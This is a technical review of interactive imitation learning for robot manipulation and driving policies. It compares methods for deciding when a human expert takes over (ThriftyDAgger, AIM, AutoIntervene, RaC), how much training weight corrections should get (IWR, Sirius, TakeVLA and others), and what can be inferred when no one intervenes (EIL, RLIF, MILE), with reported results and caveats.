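Disagreement with the expert doesn't reliably indicate danger. A robot hand moving through empty space can differ a lot from the expert without any harm, whereas a tiny difference may ruin a grasp. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines two other signals. *Novelty* is how much the actions chosen by several copies of the policy differ, where each copy is trained on a different sample of the data. *Risk* is one minus the estimated discounted chance that the robot will finish the task from its current state. Novelty alone would miss a familiar but delicate moment, such as lowering a ring over a peg.

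The user sets a budget, which was 1% in the experiments, and an intervention is then triggered by states in the top 1% for novelty or the top 1% for risk among those the policy has visited. At least 98% of visited states would trigger nothing, so familiar states with a good chance of success go unlabelled unless they fall within an intervention that has already begun. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median for visited states, so the human stays in control until the situation is safer than usual.

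This made the interventions long, as their simulated ring-and-peg task shows:

| Method | Successes without help, out of 100 | Human actions per successful training run | Robot actions per successful training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 19.8 | 88.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 13.2 | 102.1 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20.3 | 97.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 43.6 | 60.0 |

ThriftyDAgger performed best, but it also collected about twice as many human actions per successful run as HG-DAgger. Some of its lead may come from having more data, including data on what to do after the trouble has passed. The choice of states also mattered, since removing either signal cut the success rate to 49%.

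FIRE, the system of Ablett and colleagues, uses a classifier trained to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's. When the classifier flags several steps in a row, the robot stops and a person decides whether it was about to fail. If the person says no, the robot carries on and the criterion for stopping it becomes more lenient. False alarms therefore add no labels, though each one requires a person to look at a state that may be quite ordinary.

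### A gate that learns when help is needed

Fixed thresholds can keep triggering expert interventions in situations the policy has already mastered. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, which replaces them with a learned score. The score is trained on states where the expert has acted, with a target of −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the policy's action if the two differ by more than a tolerance. A second part of the training spreads high scores back to earlier moments, so the gate can act before a mistake. The expert takes over when the score exceeds the 95th percentile for the policy's own states, and gives back control when the expert's and policy's actions nearly match.

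As the policy becomes more like the expert, fewer of its actions have a target of +1, and the scores fall. AIM therefore leaves out states where the policy already acts like the expert, including difficult ones it has learned to handle. In a simple driving scene, AIM triggered expert help only near traffic cones and a roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger also triggered it along the rest of the obstacle course.

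In a driving simulator, with a budget of 2,000 steps of expert attention, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test runs, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert succeeded in 84%. However, the budget includes the time an HG-DAgger expert spends watching, so HG-DAgger received only about 900 expert actions, compared with about 1,900 for AIM. AIM's lead over ThriftyDAgger is better evidence that AIM chooses states well, because ThriftyDAgger used about 2,000 expert actions. The experts were neural networks, and Cai and colleagues did not test the method with people.

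One AIM experiment comes close to training on corrections alone. A new policy, trained from scratch on the expert actions that AIM had requested, without the two warm-up runs, did about as well as a policy trained on data from a method with constant expert monitoring. This suggests that a gate can collect enough data for a whole driving policy, at least in this simulator. But the expert had control for 24% of AIM's training steps, and a log from a car that needs help 2% of the time would probably contain a much smaller range of ordinary driving.

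### AutoIntervene: separate tests for taking and returning control

AutoIntervene (Tang and Zhi, August 2026) is designed for robot policies that plan a short sequence of movements at once, in this case 100 actions, or about three seconds of motion. If such a robot fails to grip a lid, it may smoothly carry out the rest of the lid-opening movement with nothing in its hand.

AutoIntervene computes two scores by comparing the robot's current camera images and planned movement with a memory of all the runs in its training data. *Visual support* measures how closely the images match stored ones, using the camera with the worst match. *Action risk* measures how far the planned movement is from the movements made in those similar situations, using the arm with the worst match.

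The two directions of switching use different comparisons:

- **From policy to human.** The system searches only the nearby stage of the task, because similar images at different stages can require different movements. Control passes to the human if either score falls in the worst 5% of values from held-out expert demonstrations, in two checks in a row.
- **From human to policy.** The policy keeps making plans in the background while the human works. The system searches the whole memory, because the human may have moved the task to a different stage. Control returns only when both scores are outside the worst 30% for two checks in a row.

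The second test is stricter so that the robot doesn't get control back and lose it again a moment later. States go unlabelled when they look familiar and the robot plans to do something familiar.

Tang and Zhi tested the method on seven tasks with a real two-armed robot, including folding towels and packing boxes. Each policy started from 30 demonstrations. Each of two training rounds then added the interventions from five successful runs, and two thirds of the training examples came from earlier data. They compared this with a person who chose when to switch, and with simply recording ten more full demonstrations:

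| Training data | Average success without help | Extra recorded human control per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
| Two rounds, person switches | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| Two rounds, AutoIntervene switches | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

AutoIntervene used about 74% less extra control time than the full demonstrations and produced much better policies. The recorded time excludes any time the operator spent waiting for the robot to need help. AutoIntervene beat manual switching on five of the seven tasks and lost by one trial out of 25 on each of the other two. On a longer task, packing two towels in a box, success rose from 28% to 88% over three rounds, compared with 52% after extra demonstrations.

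Tang and Zhi argue that manual switching does worse because people keep control after the robot has recovered, and this extra data "dilutes the corrective update". Corrections always make up a third of the training examples, however long the interventions are, so if half of every intervention comes after the recovery, the recovery itself makes up only a sixth.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation, because AutoIntervene also chose different moments to take control. The argument also depends on the rest of the training data being demonstrations, which already cover ordinary states. If a policy were trained only on corrections, the tail would be the main thing keeping it steady near the centre of the lane, and cutting it could do harm. ThriftyDAgger's interventions were long and gave the best policy in the ring-and-peg test, so shorter may not always be better.

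The two tests for switching worked well in a small comparison. In ten runs where someone moved a box by 5 cm, AutoIntervene caught every failure and returned control correctly each time. It interrupted none of ten undisturbed runs. Tang and Zhi's version of LazyDAgger caught 40% of the failures and interrupted eight of the ten undisturbed runs. A gate that interrupts good runs wastes the operator's time, but it also accidentally adds ordinary states to the correction data.

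### RaC: back up, correct, then stop

In RaC, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2025, a human operator decides when to step in but then follows a fixed routine. The operator backs the robot up to a familiar position, completes the current step and ends the run. To help the operator find a familiar position, the screen shows a heat map of where the robot's grippers usually were in the demonstrations.

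Backing up is often easier to learn than continuing. For example, a robot can hold a hanger above a shirt in many acceptable positions, but only a few movements will get the hanger into the collar. A robot that can back up can also try again. If each attempt works half the time and backing up always works, the chance of success within three attempts is 87.5%, but successful runs take longer.

The rule about ending the run addresses another difference from DAgger. If the operator gets the hanger into the right side of the collar and the run continues, the policy starts on the left side with the shirt lying as the operator, rather than the policy, left it. Any later corrections then come from a mixture of operator and policy behaviour.

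Ross and colleagues had to deal with the same mixture in their proof. They measure the gap between two distributions of states on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). If the expert acts at each of T steps with probability β, the gap between the states reached by the expert and policy together and those reached by the policy alone is at most 2Tβ. In a 600-step task, this bound is uninformative unless β is below 1 in 600, which is why DAgger phases the expert out. An intervention gate has no schedule for doing this. Similar reasoning suggests that the gap depends on how many runs contain an intervention, since the policy chooses every action in a run without one. RaC ends a run after the first intervention, so it avoids recording the later states that the human helped to create.

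Hu and colleagues report that RaC reached 78.3% success at hanging a shirt after about five hours of data. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75% with about 89 hours, and GR-3 reached roughly 64% with 116 hours. The comparison is rough because the robots were different and the tasks were similar but not identical. In Hu and colleagues' own laboratory, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient on this task as collecting more full demonstrations. In a simulated assembly task, people recorded three to ten times as much pushing forward as backing up without the back-up rule, and one to two times as much with it.

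When runs end early, the later steps of a task get few corrections until the policy can reach them without help. RaC partly makes up for this by adding any run in which the policy completes the whole task alone. These runs require no human control and cover every step, including many ordinary states. But their actions are the policy's own, so they can help preserve its current behaviour in those states without showing it better actions.

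## How much weight should corrections get against ordinary data?

RaC trains on both corrections and the policy's own successful runs. Engineers who combine the two have to decide how often to sample each. Corrections are scarce, so random sampling yields mostly examples of ordinary operation. But a policy trained almost entirely on corrections may lose skills it needs in ordinary operation. Several robotics groups draw half of every training batch from corrections.

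### Intervention Weighted Regression

Mandlekar and colleagues used this half-and-half rule in their 2020 method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR). IWR splits the log into D_I, the samples in which the human had control, and D_R, the samples in which the policy did. Every batch contains equal numbers of samples from each set, and the learner copies both by behavioural cloning.

This is the same as giving each correction a weight of

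α = |D_R| / |D_I|

and each policy sample a weight of 1. With 9,000 policy samples and 1,000 corrections, α is 9. A learner that drew at random would see nine policy samples for every correction. Under IWR it sees equal numbers, so any one correction turns up nine times as often as any one policy sample.

Training a policy to copy its own actions keeps it close to the previous version, a safeguard that HG-DAgger lacks. A policy that behaves much as before will run into the same difficult situations as its predecessor, which are the ones the corrections cover.

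Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated arm that picks up a rod and threads it through a ring. One operator gave 30 demonstrations, and the base policy trained on them succeeded 58.0% of the time. In each of three rounds, the operator supervised the policy until the new interventions amounted to about a third of the original demonstration data.

| Training rule | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
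|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 57.3% | 62.7% | 75.3% |
| Policy samples kept, all data drawn at random | 76.0% | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| IWR | 84.0% | 90.7% | 87.3% |

Full demonstrations, the simplest alternative, reached 76.7% with the same amount of human control, and only IWR clearly beat that. The method in the middle row kept the policy's samples without balancing them. This helped a lot in the first round but brought no further gains, and the method ended level with HG-DAgger. The figures are averages of three training runs, each scored at its best checkpoint, and some results varied by nearly ten points between runs.

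By the third round, the operator had recorded about as much intervention data as demonstration data, so HG-DAgger, like IWR, was training on roughly half corrections. The methods differed in the other half, which held only demonstrations under HG-DAgger but also included the policy's own samples under IWR. Too little weight on corrections therefore doesn't fully explain HG-DAgger's result.

### Separating the data from the training rule

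Each method in that experiment had collected its own data with its own intermediate policies. IWR might therefore have won because its better policies led to more useful interventions. To check, Mandlekar and colleagues trained all three methods on each of the three final datasets:

| Training rule | HG-DAgger's data | Unbalanced method's data | IWR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
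| Unbalanced | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

On HG-DAgger's data, switching to the IWR rule raised success by 12 points. Keeping the HG-DAgger rule and switching to IWR's data raised it by 6. So the rule mattered more than the data, and the IWR rule worked about equally well on all three datasets. Balancing added 7 to 10 points on the first two datasets but only about 1 on IWR's own, though with one operator and three training runs per cell, it's hard to know whether that pattern is real.

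The result was clearer on a second task, in which the arm puts a pod into a coffee machine and closes the lid. Three operators took part, and the base policy succeeded 52.0% of the time. HG-DAgger reached 69.6% and IWR 87.5%. Training with the IWR rule on HG-DAgger's data gave 85.6%, whereas training with the HG-DAgger rule on IWR's data gave 71.6%. Nearly all of IWR's gain over HG-DAgger therefore came from its training rule. But that rule both keeps the policy's samples and balances the batches, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

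### Sirius: four kinds of data, four weights

IWR treats everything outside an intervention alike. That set includes careful human demonstrations, competent stretches of the policy's own work, and the moments just before a takeover, when the policy was probably making a mistake. In Sirius, Liu and colleagues split the log into four classes and gave each class c the weight

w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of the log that belongs to the class and P\*(c) is the share that the designers want. They set the target for interventions at 50%, following IWR, and the target for the pre-intervention segment at zero. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the policy's ordinary samples get whatever is left.

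Suppose that demonstrations make up 20% of a log, ordinary policy samples 62%, pre-intervention samples 8% and interventions 10%:

| Class | Share of the log | Target share in Sirius | Weight in Sirius | Share under IWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 | 11% |
| Ordinary policy samples | 62% | 30% | 0.48 | 34% |
| Pre-intervention samples | 8% | 0% | 0 | 4% |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 | 50% |

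Both methods give interventions half the training weight, but they fill the other half differently. Sirius preserves the demonstrations' share because samples from an early policy are lower quality. It also stops the learner from copying the errors that led to each takeover.

Liu and colleagues then varied the intervention share on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook. They tested shares from the interventions' small original share of the log up to the largest the method allows. Success peaked at 50% and fell on either side. They suggest that a low share wastes the interventions, while a high one leaves too little variety in the training data.

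This is the best direct evidence for one half, but the sweep covered a limited range. Demonstrations keep their share, so interventions could not exceed 80% in the example above, and no policy in the sweep trained on corrections alone. The sweep also used only first-round data. In a related test, Liu and colleagues removed the special treatment of one class at a time, and success fell each time.

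In their memory experiment, Liu and colleagues tested which ordinary data is worth keeping. After three rounds, the log held more than 3,000 runs of the nut task and more than 1,600 of the tool task. They limited the memory to 500 runs and compared five rules for choosing which runs to delete: those with the fewest interventions, those with the most, the oldest, the newest, or a random selection. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions worked best. It matched or beat training on the full log, and the policy reached 90% success about twice as fast.

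This result probably means that a few hundred runs held enough ordinary operation for these two tasks, and thousands more added little. It is weak evidence that ordinary data has little value, because Sirius still gave half of its training weight to data recorded outside interventions. The limit mostly changed how many distinct examples filled each half, and this deletion rule saved the most interventions. The runs that survived also contained ordinary stretches before and after the human stepped in.

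### The shares that later systems use

Some later systems have kept IWR's 50% share and others use 20%, but not all of their designers tested the choice.

Gao and colleagues tested the widest range of shares when they trained TakeVLA, a driving system, on takeovers by an expert program. They drew between 10% and 100% of the fine-tuning samples from takeovers and the second before them, and the rest from the original driving data. TakeVLA uses 20%, which gave the best driving score, 87.25, compared with 84.79 before any takeover training. Scores declined gradually above 20% and were lowest at 100%, when the model saw no original driving data.

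*RESample* (2025) also reports a peak at 20%, in a simulated robot benchmark. Its recovery examples came from an automatic procedure that explores the policy's common deviations, so they may differ from human corrections.

Two studies of robot hands with many joints gave corrections half the total weight. In *DexHiL*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) adopted Sirius's weighting formula and set the intervention share to 50%, which they describe as "an empirical equilibrium". They compared this with no weighting but did not try other shares. After three rounds, the weighted policy pulled a tissue from its pack in 19 of 20 trials, against 16 without weighting, and picked up a soft toy in 13 of 20, against 4. The tissue difference could easily be chance, but the toy difference is less likely to be. On the toy, the unweighted policy also did worse than one trained on extra demonstrations, which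 succeeded 7 times. Some of the gap between the weighted and unweighted policies may come from the data, because each version collected its own corrections and Han and colleagues did not swap the datasets as Mandlekar and colleagues had done.

In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-handed robot to handle a marker pen, with tasks such as removing its cap and writing a word. In every correction round, they drew half of each batch from the newest round of corrections and the other half from demonstrations and older corrections.

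| Work | What counts towards the share | Share | Test of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandlekar and colleagues | All interventions so far | 50% | Compared with random drawing |
| Liu and colleagues | All interventions so far | 50% | Varied, with a peak at 50% |
| *RESample* | Generated recovery data | 20% | Varied, with a peak at 20% |
| Gao and colleagues | Takeovers and the second before each | 20% | Varied from 10% to 100%, with a peak at 20% |
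| Han and colleagues | Interventions that the data filter keeps | 50% | Compared with no weighting |
| Zhu and colleagues | Corrections from the newest round | 50% | None |

The shares in this table are hard to compare, because the same share can mean very different weights. If corrections get a share s of the training, and the log holds N_c corrections and N_o other samples, each correction has

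α = (s / (1 − s)) · (N_o / N_c)

times the weight of each other sample. TakeVLA had about 50,000 takeover-related samples from its first round and 3.1 million frames of original driving. At a 20% share, α is therefore about 15.5, higher than the 9 in the IWR example even though the share is much lower. A share of one half would have pushed α to 62.

Fine-tuning consisted of eight passes of 500,000 samples each. At 20%, the model trained on each takeover-related sample about 16 times on average and each original frame about once. At 50%, it would have trained on each takeover-related sample 40 times. The lower optimum in driving may therefore reflect how few takeovers there were relative to everything else, more than anything about driving itself.

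### What the best share depends on

Making a small set of corrections half of the training is not useful. *IntervenGen* (Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2024) tested an extreme case, with 10 human interventions and 1,000 demonstrations that a program generated from 10 human demonstrations. The simulated robots received wrong information about where objects were, so they had to notice their mistakes and recover.

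| Training data | Nut insertion | Two-piece assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demonstrations | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| Plus 10 interventions, drawn at random | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| Plus 10 interventions, drawn as often as all the demonstrations | 50% | 16% | 6% |
| Plus 1,000 interventions generated from those 10 | 98% | 70% | 80% |

The last two rows have roughly the same mix of corrections and demonstrations. Repeating 10 interventions gave small gains on two tasks and a small loss on the third, and Hoque and colleagues say the policy overfitted to them. The policy trained with 1,000 varied interventions succeeded on most trials.

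Adding corrections kept helping even after they made up half of the training data. On the two-piece task, success rose from 34% with 200 generated interventions to 70% with 1,000 and 88% with 5,000, or five interventions for every demonstration. But every test trial on this task included an error in the reported position, so recovery was part of normal operation. A robot that rarely needs to recover would gain less from such a mix and might lose more.

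The strength of the base policy should matter too. A good policy has more skill to lose, and its own samples are better examples to copy. The available results fit this idea. TakeVLA started from a strong driving model and did best with a 20% share of corrections, while the policies in DexHiL started with 2 successes in 20 on one task and none on the other, and gained from a 50% share. But TakeVLA also had far more original data, and DexHiL never tried 20%. To separate the effect of the base policy from that of the amount of original data, an experiment would have to vary the base policy while holding the dataset sizes fixed.

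The timing of corrections probably matters too. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), operators wore a headset that displayed the robot's planned movement, so they could step in before an error. The researchers warn that a larger share of late corrections makes a policy more likely to make recovery movements when nothing is wrong. Policies trained on the earlier corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recoveries in successful runs. Early corrections look more like ordinary operation, so a batch can presumably hold more of them before they cause harm.

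The effect of a fixed share also changes from round to round. In IWR and Sirius, each round ends after a set amount of intervention data. As the policy improves, it does more unaided work between interventions, so the log gains more ordinary samples per correction. A constant 50% share therefore gives each correction increasing weight relative to an ordinary sample.

In DexHiL, by contrast, the weight of each correction sample falls as corrections accumulate. Each task started with 30 demonstrations of about 10 seconds, and each round added 10 corrections of about 3 seconds. After one round, there were about 300 seconds of demonstrations and 30 seconds of corrections, so giving corrections a 50% share weighted each correction sample about 10 times as heavily as a demonstration sample. After three rounds, there were about 90 seconds of corrections, and the factor had fallen to about 3.3.

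Zhu and colleagues' rule gradually reduces the demonstrations' share of training. They began with 200 demonstrations and added 50 corrections per round. If the recordings are of similar length, demonstrations make up 50% of training in the first round and 40% in the second. By the fifth round, which they ran for one task, the share is 25%, although the nominal setting is still one half. However, the corrections also contain a good deal of ordinary work, because the operator takes over shortly before the failure and then finishes the whole task.

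The peaks at 50% in Sirius and 20% in TakeVLA both come from tests that used first-round data, so they don't show whether the best share changes as the policy improves.

### Why theory does not supply the number

None of these works derives its share from theory. Mandlekar and colleagues come closest. They treat the human as someone who shapes the training distribution q in order to maximise

E_q[log R] − KL(q ‖ p_π).

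R is the return, which measures how well a run went, and p_π is the distribution of runs that the current policy produces. The KL term measures how far q departs from p_π. The first term favours interventions that make runs succeed, and the second is a reason to keep the policy's own samples. The formula does not determine α, and they chose equal proportions because this "performs well across datasets".

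Importance weighting towards ordinary operation would count states near failure only as often as they occur, perhaps 2% of the time for a car. Giving them a much larger share makes sense only if errors near failure are more harmful or harder to train away.

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the error in each kind of state is inversely proportional to the share of training it gets. If states near failure get a share s, the expected cost is

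A/s + B/(1 − s).

Here A combines how often the policy meets states near failure, how much harm a mistake does there and how hard those states are to learn. B does the same for ordinary states. The total harm from mistakes is lowest when s/(1 − s) = √(A/B), so a share of one half is best only if A and B are equal. If states near failure make up 2% of operation and are no harder to learn, one half is best only if mistakes there do 49 times as much harm as mistakes in ordinary states. A share of 20% is best when A is one sixteenth of B.

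A share of one half is attractive when A and B are unknown. In this model, it keeps the quantity being minimized within twice its minimum, which is the best worst case of any fixed share. But the model ignores overfitting, which was the main problem with the 10 repeated interventions, and A and B are hard to know in advance.

Engineers can instead try several weightings and keep the best. *PACER* (Liu, Tian et al., 2026) did this for a robot arm that takes apart computer motherboards. The data included the robot's own attempts, human corrections and clean demonstrations. The team trained a separate policy under each of eight preset weightings and chose one using held-out recordings. That policy succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, compared with 54 for ordinary fine-tuning. The weights also depended on how much progress each recorded movement made towards its target, so the mix of data accounts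 for only part of the improvement.

This approach still requires choosing the right mix of held-out data. PACER's validation score covers clean demonstrations and the robot's own successes as well as corrections. A validation set of mostly corrections would tend to give better scores to policies trained on a high share of corrections, even if they had become worse at ordinary work.

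## What can be learned from the moments when nobody steps in?

A full log contains plenty of ordinary operation that nobody corrected. If the overseer could have taken over and chose not to, the policy's actions were probably acceptable, although the log doesn't show what the overseer would have done instead. IWR trains the policy to copy its own uncorrected actions as though they were correct. Several other methods learn which actions tend to lead to an intervention and train the policy to avoid them.

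### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues designed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) around the idea that a robot only has to be good enough for its overseer to leave it alone. EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and the policy takes the action with the lowest cost. A threshold B separates acceptable costs from bad ones. Each part of the log puts a different constraint on Q:

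| Part of the log | Constraint | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy drives, no intervention follows soon | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Policy drives, just before an intervention | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Overseer drives | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The loss is the first two penalties plus λ times the third. Spencer and colleagues set λ to 1 and B to 0.

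For example, suppose the policy went straight near the lane centre and nobody stepped in. Q currently gives that action a cost of 0.3, so the penalty is 0.3. Just before a takeover, the policy went straight at 0.9 metres. Q gives this a cost of −0.2, so the penalty is 0.2. The overseer then steered left, which has a cost of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for going straight and 0.9 for steering right. The 0.1 difference between steering left and going straight brings the total penalty to 0.6. Training lowers the cost of going straight near the centre, raises it near the edge, and makes steering left the lowest-cost choice during the recovery.

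When an action's cost is below B, the first penalty is zero, so EIL doesn't require the policy to repeat exactly what it did in an ordinary state. The second constraint uses the pre-intervention segment, which Sirius discards by giving it zero weight.

HG-DAgger uses only the third constraint, and Spencer and colleagues construct a small case in which this fails. The robot reaches a fork where the left branch always leads to trouble and the expert always rescues the robot. A policy that goes left every time and copies the rescue perfectly has no error on its correction data, yet it needs the rescue on every run. EIL penalizes going left because an intervention always follows.

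They tested the methods on a car one tenth of normal size, which had to get round a sharp right-hand corner under a human's supervision. Each method started with very poor settings and one full demonstration. Jerkiness measures how abruptly the steering angle changes, after 24 rounds of training:

| Method | Human samples until collision-free | All samples until collision-free | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
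| Behavioural cloning | Not reached with 1,680 | Not reached with 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner, but its car weaved jerkily. Spencer and colleagues blame a dataset made up largely of abrupt recoveries, the same problem as in the earlier example of steering too hard. EIL's steering was nearly as smooth as the human's. The comparison used only one corner and one supervisor. The starting data also contained very little ordinary driving, so HG-DAgger might have driven more smoothly with the thousands of demonstration labels that Kelly and colleagues had given it.

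EIL requires someone to decide how many steps before each takeover count as bad. Here it was the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres. That number was based on the car's planning horizon, which was much longer than the human's reaction time.

### RLIF: intervention as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The algorithm trains on the whole log, including the overseer's driving, but doesn't rely on that driving being good. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid that situation than to copy the braking.

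RLIF doesn't need a fixed window of bad steps, because reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, an action that makes an intervention certain 50 steps later has a value of about −0.6.

The method needs a link between interventions and true value. Luo and colleagues assume that the overseer steps in with a high probability β, such as 95%, whenever

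Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ,

and with probability 1 − β otherwise. Here π is the policy, π_exp is the overseer's own way of acting, Q_ref is the overseer's judgement of how well things will turn out, and δ is how much worse the policy's action can be before the overseer objects. The overseer may be a much better judge than driver, so the judgement has its own reference policy, π_ref.

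Let V be the expected total of the true reward, discounted by γ, and let V* be the best achievable total. Under these assumptions, the policy π̃ that RLIF learns satisfies

V* − V(π̃) ≤ min{V* − V(π_ref), V* − V(π_exp)} + δε/(1 − γ).

The error rate ε is the larger of the rates at which the learned policy disagrees with π_exp and with π_ref. DAgger's bound under the same assumptions is identical except that V* − V(π_exp) replaces the minimum. RLIF's bound is therefore never worse, and it is better when the overseer's judgement is better than their driving.

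The last term is a problem for data gathered near failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the largest possible total is 100. With ε at 0.2 and a strict overseer whose δ is 0.05, the last term is 1. If the overseer instead tolerates actions with losses of up to 5, the last term is 100, as large as the largest possible total, so the bound guarantees nothing. Overseers who wait until a car is near the edge are closer to the tolerant overseer than to the strict one.

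In simulation, RLIF did very well when the overseer judged well but acted badly. On a walking task where the expert scored about 20% of the reference level, RLIF reached 103% and HG-DAgger reached 12%. RLIF reached only 19% when the same expert stepped in at random moments, so the timing mattered. It mattered less on a hopping task, where RLIF averaged 91% with random interventions and 109% with well-timed ones. With a real robot and a human overseer, RLIF learned to insert a tight-fitting peg every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds. Luo and colleagues also found that the policies got worse as they made the simulated overseer's judgement less accurate.

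### MILE: how much a lack of intervention proves

The formula that Korkmaz and Bıyık use in MILE for the probability of an intervention depends on the effort c of stepping in and on the value Q of different actions. Nobody knows Q, so they assume that the human chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). It follows that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s),

where π_h is the human's policy. A neural network stands in for π_h, and the same network later controls the robot. A second network estimates what the human expects the robot to do. Half of the loss measures how well the two networks predict whether the human stepped in at each moment, and the other half measures how well the policy matches the human's actions during interventions. Every uneventful moment therefore affects the policy, because the model has to explain why nobody took over.

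By the same formula, this evidence weakens quickly as c rises. Suppose the human's action would be better than the robot's by either 0.5 (a small lapse) or 2 (a serious one). If c is 1, the human stays out 69% of the time after the small lapse and 16% after the serious one, so staying out favours the small lapse by more than four to one. If c is 3, the human stays out 99% and 84% of the time, so staying out is hardly any evidence of which lapse occurred.

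Korkmaz and Bıyık had a robot arm fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius improved little. In a study with ten people, MILE predicted interventions better than a plain neural network did. MILE also did best in simulation, but the simulated overseers followed MILE's own model of when to step in.

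MILE assumes that the human knows what the robot tends to do. It also considers only the current state, so it leaves out slow progress, which people reacted to in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Those researchers warn that methods developed with simulated overseers may not work as well with real ones.

### Labelling the states around a takeover

If overseers react late, the most useful states to label may be those just before they act. Two recent driving methods try to learn more from this period.

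Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, the same team that developed AIM, show the overseer where the car is heading. The display draws the car's path for the next ten steps, or one second, assuming that it repeats its current action. If the path looks dangerous, the overseer takes over before the danger arrives. The system then labels the first L predicted states on that path, recording in each that the human's action a_h is better than the policy's action a_n. These states never actually occurred. For each one, the policy's loss includes

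−log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)),

where s̃ is the predicted state, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the policy comes to prefer the human's action. A behavioural cloning loss on the real interventions is added to it.

A longer horizon L covers more of the dangerous states, but the human chose a_h for the current state, and that action may be wrong several steps later. Performance in the driving simulator peaked at L = 4. With real people supervising for 10,000 steps, the policy succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 45% for ThriftyDAgger, 23% for IWR and 1% for EIL. EIL's low score is hard to interpret, because people were in control for 69% of its training steps and it had few uneventful stretches to learn from. In a separate test with a program as the overseer, removing the labels on predicted states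 cut the success rate from 81% to 42%.

TakeVLA (Gao and colleagues, March 2026) labels states that did occur. An earlier system by an overlapping team, described in *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), learned only from what happened after each takeover. It trained the policy first to copy the expert's driving and then to prefer the expert's actions to its own. TakeVLA also learns from the last second before the takeover.

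There is no expert steering to copy from that second, but TakeVLA's model writes a short sentence about what to do and why before it plans a path, and the expert program knows why it is about to step in. Gao and colleagues therefore supply the missing sentence. If a collision is coming, a mild instruction to slow down becomes "Stop now to avoid a collision". The loss is

L = L_language + (1 − m) · L_driving,

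where m is 1 in the second before a takeover and 0 otherwise. The model learns what it should have written in that second, and nobody tells it how to steer. Other training exercises keep its driving consistent with its sentences, so a better sentence should lead to better driving.

Gao and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time in the first round of training. Time to collision is the average time before the car would hit the road users ahead of it at current speeds:

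| Training | Driving score | Routes completed without violations | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeover training | 84.79 | 64.8% | 7.23 s |
| Takeover data | 86.22 | 68.5% | 7.56 s |
| Plus more urgent sentences | 86.73 | 68.0% | 7.53 s |
| Plus the second before takeover | 87.25 | 68.4% | 7.99 s |
| Plus practice in reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.8% | 8.16 s |

The extra second increased the safety margin but had little effect on the other two measures. After three rounds, the full method reached a driving score of 89.72 and completed 73.7% of routes without violations. The car's speed relative to traffic was almost unchanged, so the larger margin did not come from driving too cautiously everywhere.

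These results rely on an expert that reacts almost instantly and records its reasons, and a human driver who grabs the wheel does neither. In the simulator study by Mole and colleagues, people typically took more than two seconds to respond to a moderate drift, so a one-second window might begin after the mistake.

### When doing nothing is not approval

Reaction delay is the best-tested objection. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car in traffic. The overseers sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. In all these cases, the log contains bad driving with no intervention.

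On a simulated motorway, the car trained with EIL on this data drove the fastest of all and crashed or left the road in every test, after an average of 130 units of distance. HG-DAgger's car covered 510 units and failed in 85% of tests. Zhu and colleagues argue that EIL had learned to treat states as safe merely because nobody had stepped in yet. The two methods performed about equally well at a roundabout, so delayed intervention does not always do this much damage.

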